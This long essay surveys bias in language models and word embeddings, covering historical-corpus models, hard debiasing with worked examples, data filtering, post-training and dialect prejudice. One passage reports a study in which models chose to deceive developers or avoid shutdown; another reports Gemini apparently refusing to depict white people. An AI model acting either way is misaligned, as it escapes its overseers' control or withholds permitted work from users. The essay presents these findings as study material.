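A model trained from scratch on old text can give odd answers to questions that assume later knowledge. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. When he prompted the largest one about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year as 1896 and described a building that collapsed and killed a crown prince. We should expect such an answer from a model trained on nothing published after 1918, although it would be a bad mistake in an encyclopedia.

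Post-training can give these models modern attitudes if the example answers are modern. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts from before 1931 in *Introducing talkie*. They wrote its first example answers from sources such as old etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but then had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its replies, which they acknowledge shapes its behaviour anachronistically. After this training, a smaller version wrote in bulleted lists, like a web article.

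Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to prevent this by building every example answer from a historical passage. An answer could contain only words from its passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". This kept out modern vocabulary, but a modern model helped choose which answers to keep, so modern preferences could still have entered. They also traced the model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a source with a misleading date. Their catalogue dated some journals by the year they began, which let in volumes printed decades later. They found this leak by asking about a dated event, but leaked social values are harder to detect because they don't come with a date.

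The argument for leaving prejudice in these models is that it is historical evidence. Kocur prompted his two larger models with a period phrase meaning "the Jewish question in Galicia", and the smaller of the two described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of hostile writing at the time. He argues that suppressing such output would make the model less useful for historical research. This is hard to dispute for research on how antisemitic writing worked, because a model with the prejudice suppressed would make the period's newspapers seem more tolerant than they were.

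But the output is weaker evidence than the documents. The larger model answered the same prompt in the style of a population study, and within three lines it put 700,000 foreign Jews in a province where it counted only 82,000 in all. It had learned how such articles sounded and made up the figures. A historian can use the model to notice a pattern, but then has to check the newspapers to see whether anyone wrote that way, and how often.

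The documents also don't represent everyone who was alive. Harvard Library's collections supply 97.7 per cent of the text used by Luo and colleagues, who describe their model as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview". A single institution digitized about four fifths of Kocur's text. Göttlich and colleagues report that one speaker at their workshop warned that such models depend on which archives survived, which ones libraries scanned and which languages dominate them. People who couldn't write, or whose papers nobody kept, have almost no influence on the result. So a model can be faithful to the printed record of 1913 and still be a poor guide to what most people thought.

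A model that is useful for research may also be unfit to talk to the public. Kocur released his models to researchers with a content warning and terms of use, but he recommends against any public chat service without a filter and a clear explanation of what the model is. These positions are consistent because the risk depends on the reader. A historian knows that a sentence about Jewish tavern-keepers comes from a simulation of old newspapers, but someone who gets the same sentence after asking a general assistant about immigration could take it as information or advice.

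### Word associations and occupational statistics

Another defence of fidelity is that removing a model's associations also removes knowledge. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) made this case for word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. Word embeddings are an older technique that represents each word as a list of about 300 numbers. A program calculates these numbers from the words that appear nearby, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

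They adapted a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. People are faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the reverse. The version for embeddings replaces speed with similarity. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean similarity of w to the words in A − mean similarity of w to the words in B

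The effect size is the difference between the average scores of two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across both groups. Its maximum is 2. In embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, the effect size was 1.50 for flowers over insects. It was 1.41 for European American names over African American names, meaning the European American names were closer to words like "love" and "peace". Male names were also closer to career words, and female names to family words.

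The same method also recovered facts. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured how strongly the names of 50 occupations were associated with female words, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women. Nobody had given the program any labour statistics, so this is their best evidence that the associations contain knowledge as well as prejudice.

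The 0.90 correlation is weaker evidence that the text describes the workforce accurately. It shows only that web text mostly ranks occupations in the right order, not how close the text's associations are to the actual percentages. A researcher needs labour statistics to fit the line that converts an association into a percentage.

An association also doesn't reveal what the writers thought. The web text had an unknown mix of authors, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say it represents no single population. In a comment on Narayanan's post about the work, Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Harald Korneliussen wrote that even a rant against linking men with programming would probably strengthen the link.

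### Keeping the associations and controlling their use

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues conclude that developers should be sceptical of debiasing, including the method that Bolukbasi and colleagues had recently proposed for embeddings. In their view, debiasing changes what a system perceives when the problem is how it acts. They give the example of a link between occupations and gender, which does harm when a system judges job applicants. A developer who removes the link to protect applicants also removes information that a researcher needs to work out from old job advertisements whether men or women did a job.

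They argue that this knowledge would be lost but do not measure the loss. In the comments on Princeton CITP's post, Hal Daumé III objected to the strongest wording, that "bias is meaning", saying he found it hard to see gender as part of what "doctor" means. Bryson replied that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use. Even if she is right, a program doesn't need every expectation for every task. A translation program can handle "doctor" well without associating the word with men, so how much is lost by removing an association depends on the use, as the job advertisements suggest.

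They propose instead leaving the associations in place and adding a separate part that governs how the system uses them. People can do something like this when they notice a prejudice in themselves and decide not to act on it. The work appeared in *Science* in 2017, with the word "necessarily" dropped from its title. Narayanan later said in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that developers should treat biases as part of the language and state explicitly which ones are acceptable.

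Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and in 2016 Google Translate turned a sentence meaning "he or she is a doctor" into "He is a doctor" and the matching sentence about a nurse into "She is a nurse". Under the proposed rule for acting on associations, the system could retain the information that most nurses are women but offer both pronouns whenever the original doesn't specify gender. The developer could publish the rule, apply it only to translation, and revise it if opinions changed. Revising it would be much harder if the developer had built the decision into the representation of every word.

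Prejudice can return through a proxy, an objection that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues raise against debiasing and that also applies to rules. They imagine a program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant the words are. It would score a review higher if the actors had European American names. A rule to ignore names would fix that, but the program might pick up the same prejudice from the names of neighbourhoods or styles of music. Somebody has to think of each case and decide what counts as prejudice. For example, they also found the stigma attached to mental illness in embeddings, and they ask who should decide whether to correct it.

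They also suggest choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible. This fits awkwardly with the rest of their argument, because leaving out prejudiced text removes associations just as debiasing does, only earlier. A historian couldn't use a model trained on such text to learn what the omitted writers said.

Their distinction between knowledge and action is harder to apply to current assistants, because post-training adjusts the same parameters that hold the knowledge. As Shapira and colleagues interpret them, the results from the games suggest that post-training mostly changes which patterns a model expresses and leaves the knowledge in place. On that reading, post-training resembles a rule for acting. Whether the knowledge remains may not matter much to a researcher, though, if no prompt can bring the original patterns back. A developer can avoid most of the conflict by releasing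 the base model for research and the post-trained one for the public.

### What users can see

The last argument for fidelity is that people can correct a bias only if they can see it. If a model openly associates doctors with men, people can at least notice the problem. A model whose output doesn't show the association might still use it when ranking job applicants. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues consider it an advantage of machines that open inspection can expose their errors, so that people can monitor and correct them.

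However, most users will never inspect a model's associations as auditors do. An English speaker who reads "He is a doctor" in a translation can't tell that the Turkish sentence left the gender open. Anyone who collects thousands of answers can see the association between surgeons and men, but a user who asks for one story about a surgeon and gets a man can't tell whether the model would write a woman 15 per cent of the time or 50.

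Open prejudice can be rare enough to escape notice too. Kocur gave his largest model neutral openings and collected 2,577 continuations, of which 12.4 per cent mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. He read 32 of those and judged three to be prejudiced. At that rate, about one continuation in 86 would contain prejudice, though with so few readings the true rate could be several times higher or lower. When five language models scored a similar set, the highest estimate of the prejudiced share was 6.3 times the lowest. A user could read dozens of passages without finding an example, and two users might disagree about whether a passage was prejudiced. Leaving a bias in the model lets people correct it only if someone also measures it and publishes the result.

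## When a model should depart from its corpus, and how debiasing does it

Most people use a language model to do things like translate a letter, find a web page or shortlist job applicants, not to study its training text. They gain nothing from an accurate copy of the corpus's prejudices, and the model's output can also affect people who never used it.

### Reasons for correction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, imagine a web search for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. In their example, the university's directory has 127 student pages that differ only in the student's name, and the search engine uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The embeddings help it match terms with similar meanings, such as "graduate research assistant" and "PhD student", but they also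 place male names closer to computing terms, so it ranks John's page above Mary's. The association may well reflect that most programmers are men, but it is a bad reason to rank Mary lower, because her page already shows that she is a computer science student.

The harm in this example comes from the ranking, so a developer could change the ranking and leave the embedding alone, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues proposed. That works when the developer knows how the system will be used. A general assistant has so many uses that nobody can write a rule for each, so its ordinary behaviour has to be acceptable in uses nobody planned for. This is a reason to correct the assistant, but not the base model, which a researcher might need uncorrected.

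Another reason for correction is that a model's output becomes training text, because people publish what models write and developers later collect it from the web. Suppose women are 15 per cent of the surgeons in a corpus, and a model trained on it amplifies the imbalance, so that women are only 10 per cent of the surgeons in its stories. If a fifth of the surgeons in the next model's corpus come from those stories and the rest are still 15 per cent women, the overall share of women falls to 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10, or 14 per cent.

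Model-written text can change later models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them what an AI assistant would do in various situations. Each question had an acceptable option and a harmful one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding being shut down. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful option 45 per cent of the time. This fell to 9 per cent when about 1 per cent of the training text was model-written documents about AI systems behaving well. However, the team generated thousands of documents for each situation, whereas the model output that people publish is spread across every subject.

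But model-written text doesn't always strengthen a prejudice. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes a collection of synthetic training text in Indian languages, measured religious stereotypes with the word-association test that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues devised. In textbook-style Hindi text, the effect size fell from 1.43 in the source documents to 1.14 in the generated text. Corrections also spread the same way prejudices do. If the model in the surgeon example made 50 per cent of its surgeons women, the next corpus would have 22 per cent, and other developers would train on it without having chosen the 50 per cent target. So the feedback is a reason to be careful about any departure from the corpus, but it can't show which share of women is right.

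Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) give a third reason in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that web text over-represents the views of people who already have power, and that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in it than in the general population. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, an early language model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that 8.8 to 15 per cent were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off the large sites, and blogs that few pages link to, such as those where older people discuss age discrimination, are less likely to end up in a corpus.

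These figures describe people's demographics rather than their opinions. The Reddit survey also covers the people who chose the links, who may differ in age and sex from the people who wrote the linked articles. The claim that white supremacist and misogynistic views are over-represented is plausible, but to establish it someone would have to measure how often the corpus expresses those views and compare the result with a survey of how many people hold them. Even then, over-representation would justify only a limited correction. If 10 per cent of documents expressed a view that 4 per cent of people hold, that would be a reason to bring the model's share down to 4 per cent, but a developer who wanted to bring it to zero would need a moral objection to the view itself.

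Some departures from a corpus are easy to justify. A corpus contains calls for racial violence, but an assistant shouldn't recommend it in proportion to them. Stories about machines that deceive their makers are a less obvious case, because they are harmless as fiction but a model may treat them as a description of how it should behave. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the training text, a model trained on the remaining text chose the harmful option 31 per cent of the time, down from 45 per cent.

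The hard part is deciding which values belong on the list. Bender and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the #MeToo movement changed many people's judgement of sexual harassment and that any definition built into a program will agree with some people's views and conflict with others'. They also warn of "value-lock", in which a model trained on old text keeps older attitudes in use. A list of forbidden views written today could have the same effect in 20 years. This reason for correction is therefore strongest for values that almost everyone rejects, and it gives little guidance on views about the welfare state. It also applies to what a model recommends, not to what it can recognize, because a model that has never seen racist writing can't help a moderator identify it.

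### Removing a gender direction from word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a correction algorithm, hard debiasing, for word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They tested it on an embedding that Google had trained on news articles. They scaled each word's list to length 1. To measure how similar two words are, one multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results to get the dot product. A higher dot product means greater similarity.

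The first step is to find the direction in the embedding that corresponds to gender. Subtracting "he" from "she" only approximates it, because paired words also differ in other ways ("man" can be an exclamation, for example). The team therefore took ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John", and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. They called it g and gave it a length of 1.

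An invented embedding with three numbers per word is enough to show the rest. Suppose that g is (1, 0, 0), with positive values on the female side, and that

- she = (0.60, 0.80, 0)
- he = (−0.28, 0.96, 0)
- receptionist = (0.48, 0.64, 0.60)

The similarity of "receptionist" to "she" is 0.48 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 0.80, or 0.80. Its similarity to "he" is 0.48.

The second step, neutralizing, removes the gender component from every word that the developer considers neutral:

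w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Here w·g is the dot product of the word's vector with g, which is 0.48 for "receptionist". Subtracting 0.48 times g leaves (0, 0.64, 0.60). The algorithm then divides this vector by its length, 0.877, to bring the length back to 1, and gets (0, 0.73, 0.68).

Neutralizing isn't enough, because "she" and "he" also differ in their second number. The third step, equalizing, makes the two words in a pair differ only in gender. For words a and b with average μ, the algorithm removes the gender component from the average to get ν, then places the words at equal distances on either side:

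ν = μ − (μ·g)g

a′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × g

b′ = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × g

The average of "she" and "he" is (0.16, 0.88, 0), so ν is (0, 0.88, 0) and the square root is 0.475. The new "she" is (0.475, 0.88, 0) and the new "he" is (−0.475, 0.88, 0).

| Stage | Similarity of "receptionist" to "she" | Similarity of "receptionist" to "he" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original embedding | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| After neutralizing | 0.58 | 0.70 |
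| After equalizing | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In this example, neutralizing alone would have made "receptionist" more male than female.

Equalizing a pair of words can remove a useful difference in meaning. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but can't "grandmother" one. They therefore offer a softer version, which tries to reduce the gender component of neutral words while keeping the similarities between words close to their original values. The developer sets a number that controls the balance between these two goals.

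The team automatically generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" from the news embedding and asked ten people to rate each one. Hard debiasing reduced the share that a majority considered stereotyped from 19 to 6 per cent. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

### Deciding which associations to keep

A person has to decide which words the algorithm should treat as neutral. "Queen" and "receptionist" both lean female, but the vectors don't show that the association is part of the definition of "queen" and a stereotype for "receptionist". Suppose "queen" is (0.60, 0, 0.80) and "king" is (−0.60, 0, 0.80). Neutralizing would turn both into (0, 0, 1), and the embedding could no longer distinguish a queen from a king.

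Bolukbasi and colleagues started with words whose dictionary definitions contained terms such as "female", "man" or "sister". They selected 218 of these by hand as gender-specific, including "queen", and treated all the others, including "receptionist", as neutral. When in doubt they chose neutral, because they had web search in mind. For instance, they treated "vest" as neutral because women wear vests too, although the dictionary defines a vest as a men's undergarment. They then trained a classifier on these choices to cover the full embedding of three million words and phrases. The classifier extended the gender-specific list to 6,449 entries.

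They describe the choice as partly subjective, and the list reflects this. They name "beard", "estrogen" and "rabbi" as words with a usual gender and some exceptions, but only "beard" and "estrogen" are on the list. "Housewife", "maid" and "handyman" are also on it, so those words keep their gender. The analogies that most raters still considered stereotyped after debiasing include "hostess" with "bartender", "ballerina" with "dancer" and "maid" with "housekeeper", and each contains a word from the list. "Nurse" is also difficult, because the embedding has a single set of numbers for both the job, which men and women can do, and breastfeeding, which only women do.

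Newer methods that don't use the list still require the same decision. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on groups of sentences that differ only in the kind of person mentioned, such as whether a young woman or a young man often appears in a hospital. The training penalizes every difference between the model's predictions for the sentences in a group. Lan and colleagues admit that some associations are harmless, such as the expectation that Christians are more likely than followers of other religions to be in churches, but they leave the problem of distinguishing these from harmful ones to future work.

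### How the dispute began

Ben Schmidt, a cultural historian, compared hard debiasing with the opposing proposal within weeks of its publication. *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016), a post on his blog Sapping Attention, discussed it alongside a draft of the paper by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. Schmidt had published a simpler method in 2015, meant to remove gender from an embedding entirely, and he considered hard debiasing better.

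He wrote that hard debiasing, taken to its limit, assumes that anyone who can name a prejudice can remove it with linear algebra. He called the opposing view "more tragic" because, on that view, prejudice and meaning are too entangled for engineers to separate safely. He doubted the evidence for the opposing view. An embedding is a compressed table of which words appear near each other, so it can't prove much about what meaning is.

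Schmidt was more worried about who would take responsibility. He thought a system that recommends jobs should obviously be debiased, and that telling engineers to consult ethicists first would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. He also saw that the two sides might not disagree much, since perhaps embeddings should be distributed unchanged and then debiased by the people who use them, for their own purposes. Schmidt agreed that biased embeddings are sometimes useful, but he expected that hardly anyone would debias them under this arrangement.

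If he was right, most people get whatever version the developer distributes. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend erring on the side of neutrality for a similar reason. They accept that the link between men and programming could be a useful statistic in some applications, but they think the risk of amplifying stereotypes is greater. They note that some people would rather debias society than embeddings, and reply that less biased software might help society a little. They offer no evidence for this, but the objection is weak anyway because a developer can work on both.

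### Changing the training text

Hard debiasing doesn't transfer directly to current models, because they don't store one fixed set of numbers for each word's meaning. Developers can instead change the training text by filtering some of it out, reweighting it by repeating or dropping documents, or adding new text.

Filtering can target anything that a word list or classifier recognizes, and it works well for a subject with its own vocabulary. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model and found it better to remove individual tokens than whole documents. They estimate that filtering made their largest models need about 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same medical ability. Values are harder to filter, since supporters and opponents of a larger welfare state use mostly the same words.

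Filters aimed at hateful or sexual text can also remove text by or about the people a developer hoped to protect. The public corpus C4 excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Bender and colleagues predicted that this would suppress writing by gay and transgender people, who use some of those words about themselves. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters, including C4's word list, on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list flagged 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning people who aren't transgender. The difference fits the prediction, but the comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so these percentages aren't the shares of all such sentences that the list would remove.

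Two linguistics students then judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters flagged. The figure for all filtered text could be quite different, because the team deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. But even a much lower figure would mean the filters removed a lot of text that readers find acceptable.

Filtering may also make a model less capable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments in which, given enough computation, not filtering the data worked best. The experiments tested filters for quality, so they don't rule out filtering for values, but developers can't assume that a values filter will also improve the model.

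Reweighting can bring a group's share of a corpus to a chosen level. To raise women from 15 to 30 per cent of the surgeons, a developer could count each passage about a female surgeon roughly 2.4 times. But some of those passages remark on how unusual it is for a surgeon to be a woman, and those remarks would also count 2.4 times.

Adding sentences with the genders swapped avoids this. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) used a corpus of 100 million words in which male terms were twice as common as female ones. For each sentence with a gendered term, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus 59 per cent larger. A small model trained on the expanded corpus showed clearly less stereotyping than one trained on the original. Adding the same number of random duplicates instead reduced stereotyping only slightly, so most of the improvement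 came from the balance rather than the extra text.

Swapping works much less well for characteristics other than gender. A writer may reveal that an engineer is a woman only because the sentence needs a pronoun, but usually has a reason for mentioning that someone is Buddhist. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025), a person checked a simple program's decisions about what to swap in 100 sentences for each characteristic. The decisions were right in 40 per cent of cases for gender and 6 per cent for religion. A more careful program raised these figures to 77 and 46 per cent. But it found few sentences about religion that it could safely change, so the measured imbalance between religions fell by only 7 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for gender.

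Adding text can also teach behaviour that is rare in the corpus, which filtering can't do. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples reduced harmful choices much more than removing discussion of AI did. This was true even for situations that the added documents didn't cover, where models made harmful choices 6 per cent of the time after the additions and 22 per cent after the removals. The added documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by at most four percentage points. These results concern how a model expects an AI system to behave, so they may not carry over to gender or politics.

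### Written principles, preferences and instructions

Most corrections to current assistants happen after pretraining. A developer can write down how the model should behave and use that text in training. Tice and colleagues name two such methods. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model also uses principles to choose the better of two answers. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason about written rules before it answers.

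Developers can write principles for anything they can describe, including exceptions. "Don't take sides on contested political questions, but correct false statements of fact" would be hard to express as a filter. But this wording doesn't define which questions are contested, so someone or something has to decide. If a model decides during training, its own leanings can affect which answers it rewards.

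Preference training works from comparisons, so it can target qualities that people recognize but find hard to define, such as a condescending tone. It teaches little about subjects that the comparisons leave out. Tice and colleagues gave their models standard post-training with 270,000 preference pairs, of which 26,000 concerned safety. The safety pairs mostly covered toxic language and dangerous requests, not deception by the model. After this training, the model that had earlier been trained on the good examples made harmful choices slightly more often, which the team attributes to the mismatch. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) argues that the last stretch of pretraining also influences how much subsequent preference training erodes a model's learned refusals.

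Preferences are also a poor way to reach a particular share of women, because a rater sees only one story at a time. If raters always prefer the story about a woman, training raises the odds of a woman by the same factor in every occupation. As in the earlier surgeon example, a factor that gives the right share for surgeons would produce too many women in occupations where the model already wrote mostly women.

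A system instruction is the easiest correction to make and to reverse. It can target one product or one group of users. But the model treats each conversation separately, so if it is told to make half of all surgeons women, it can't keep count across conversations. It has to choose at random each time, and it may do so badly. An instruction may also fail to overcome what the model learned earlier. Tice and colleagues told their post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the one trained on ordinary web text still chose the harmful option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained with the good examples.

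Developers can also add a guardrail, a separate model that blocks unsuitable requests or answers. What it blocks depends on what its maker considers harmful. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. About two thirds of the flags from Meta's guardrail were for intellectual property or privacy, while 22.8 per cent of those from Alibaba's were for politically sensitive topics. A developer that installs someone else's guardrail therefore adopts values it may never have discussed.

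### What a claim of intended correction must supply

A developer who says that a gap between a model's values and its training text is an intended correction needs to specify the correction's target, its scope, the reason for it and a test of it. A developer who says only "We made the model less biased" has specified none of these.

The target has to specify where the model should end up. Without one, nobody can tell whether 30 per cent women among surgeons means the correction was right, too small or too large. A target can be a number or a rule, but it has to fit the method. If a developer wants equal shares but its only tool is a uniform preference for women, training will usually miss the target.

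The scope is the set of cases the correction applies to. Bolukbasi and colleagues defined theirs with a published list of 218 words, so readers can object to entries such as "maid" or "rabbi". Lan and colleagues have no equivalent, so their method would treat an accurate expectation about churchgoers as a bias.

A developer's reason for departing from the corpus has to support the specific target chosen. If male surgeons are over-represented on the web, that could justify raising the share of surgeons a model portrays as women from 15 per cent to 30, their share of the workforce. Raising it to 50 would require an argument about equality. If the developer states that argument, people who disagree can dispute it instead of guessing at a motive.

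The test must be one the model could fail. It should also cover what the developer meant to leave unchanged. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked that their debiased embedding could still solve ordinary analogies. The table shows what a full claim might look like for the two invented cases.

| | Surgeons in stories | Contested political questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Women are 45 to 55 per cent of surgeons | The model explains the main positions and endorses none |
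| Scope | Stories in which the user leaves the gender open, except those set in the past | Policies on which the main parties disagree, unless the user asks for one side's case |
| Reason | Readers of either sex should be able to picture themselves in the job | An assistant with millions of users shouldn't sway elections |
| Test | Count the surgeons in 1,000 stories, and check that the model still gives 30 per cent when asked about the workforce | Have people from several parties rate essays on 50 policies, and check that the model still corrects false figures |

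The developer should write all this down before anyone measures the result. Otherwise, the developer could choose a target to match the result, such as 50 per cent after an audit has found that 52 per cent of the surgeons a model describes are women. Even if the claim is complete, a reader can reject the correction because they disagree with the standard behind it.

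## Checking whether a correction did what was intended

A developer can state a correction's target, scope, reason and test and still end up with a defective model. The correction may remove a bias where the developer measures it but leave some of it elsewhere. It may also go past its target or change answers it was never meant to change.

### What debiasing left in word embeddings

Hard debiasing, which removes a gender direction from word embeddings, passed its developers' tests. But a word's position also depends on its similarity to thousands of other words, and removing one direction barely changes most of those similarities. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested whether these similarities still reveal the old gender associations.

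The invented three-number embedding from the previous section shows how they could. "Receptionist" was (0.48, 0.64, 0.60), and the first number was the gender component. Suppose "hairdresser" is (0.40, 0.60, 0.69) and "captain" is (−0.48, 0.64, −0.60). Neutralizing sets the first number of each word to zero and rescales the rest. "Receptionist" has a similarity of 0.99 to "hairdresser" before and after neutralizing, and its similarity to "captain" rises only from −0.18 to 0.06. The third number still separates the two words that leaned female from the one that leaned male.

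Gonen and Goldberg removed openly gendered words such as "mother" and "queen" from the real embedding's vocabulary, which left 26,189 words. They took the 500 that leaned most female before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most male, and used a clustering program to sort them into two groups based only on their similarity to each other. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict a word's original leaning, and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time on either test.

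They repeated this for GN-GloVe, a method that trains an embedding from scratch and pushes the gender information into a single number, which the user can delete. The last row of the table gives the correlation between an occupation's original gender leaning and the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

| Test | Hard debiasing: before | Hard debiasing: after | GN-GloVe: ordinary version | GN-GloVe: debiased version |
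| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering, words sorted correctly | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, words predicted correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Occupations, correlation with neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

A program can discriminate without using "he" or "she". Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program that ranks CVs based on a company's past hiring. If the company mostly hired men, the program could learn to prefer words associated with men, and many words would keep that association after debiasing.

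However, some of the information the tests recovered isn't prejudice. The words that had leaned most female include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those that had leaned most male include "rookie" and "training camp". A classifier can separate many of these words because some are about clothes or babies and others are about sport. An embedding that didn't allow this would have lost part of their meaning. The tests also used the most strongly gendered words, so recovery rates for ordinary words would probably be lower. The result for occupations is better evidence that bias remained, because the words nearest a job title shouldn't depend on whether men or women usually do the job. Hard debiasing reduced that correlation, but most of it remained.

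### Prejudice triggered by dialect

Post-training can leave a similar residue in language models. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and asked for adjectives describing the writer. They repeated this with the tweets translated into standard American English and compared the probabilities of each adjective. The prompts never mentioned race. Separately, they asked the models directly about African Americans.

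When GPT-4 was asked openly about African Americans, its five strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When it was given only text in African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Further experiments with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the result.

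To see what training on human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which didn't have it, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. People rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rating for open questions rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while the average for dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be chance. They conclude that human feedback widened the gap between the two, which is true, but it did so by improving the open answers, and the hidden prejudice didn't measurably grow. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models.

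The associations affected decisions in hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted writers of African American English 68.7 per cent of the time and writers of standard English 62.1 per cent of the time. When sentencing murderers, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. Only two of the 12 models had received human feedback training, so these averages mostly describe older systems.

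Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers knew to filter and train against open racism but hadn't thought to look for prejudice against a dialect. Filtering and preference training may even add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes research in which corpus filters removed a disproportionate share of African American English, and reward models, which score answers during preference training, tended to give texts in that dialect lower scores.

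### Retests on newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024. The models rated the same pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When they rated each tweet separately, they favoured the standard version on nearly every trait, usually by a small or moderate amount. The gap generally widened when both versions appeared in one prompt, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size grew by 52 per cent. Employers compare applicants with each other, so a test that presents one text at a time may underestimate the remaining bias.

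Some of that gap may reflect the quality of the writing rather than prejudice against people. The models rated the tweets rather than their writers, and the largest differences were in how articulate, coherent and sophisticated the tweets seemed. Paid annotators translated the tweets into the standard versions and may have tidied up the writing.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried a correction, fine-tuning Llama to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. The effect size fell for half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but in side-by-side comparisons it fell for four traits and rose for the other eight. A developer who tested only separate ratings could easily have reported a partial success.

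Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models with questions about housing. African American English made negative adjectives more likely for a prospective roommate in all ten models and for a neighbour in nine. Averaged over all the housing questions, the increase was about 17 per cent. As a baseline for the effect of a meaningless change, they replaced the dialect texts with statements about liking red or blue. Dialect had only a modestly larger effect than colour preference. "Clean" and "dirty" both became more likely for roommates who wrote in African American English, so part of the effect isn't a stereotype. The prejudice is consistent across models but looks fairly weak in this test.

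*Aligned but Blind* (2025) offers a possible reason why corrections miss hidden bias. It compared a base model with a post-trained one on a task of matching the words "black" and "white" with negative or positive ideas. Choosing at random would match "black" with the negative ideas 50 per cent of the time. The base model did so 64.1 per cent of the time and the post-trained model 91.4 per cent, although post-training had reduced the model's open bias. When the prompts made clear that the words referred to race, the post-trained model's figure was 38.5 per cent. The paper argues that the post-trained model treats the ambiguous words as colours, so its training against racism has no effect. If so, some of the 91.4 per cent may be ordinary colour symbolism, such as black for mourning, and not a judgement about people.

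Newer models may have less of this remaining bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less bias in some cases when models reason before answering, as many current ones do. But the finding covers only some biases, so a developer would still have to test for the one it tried to correct.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In the best-known case of a correction going too far, Google's Gemini app produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings in February 2024 (Gizmodo, 2024) and apparently refused to produce pictures of white people. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

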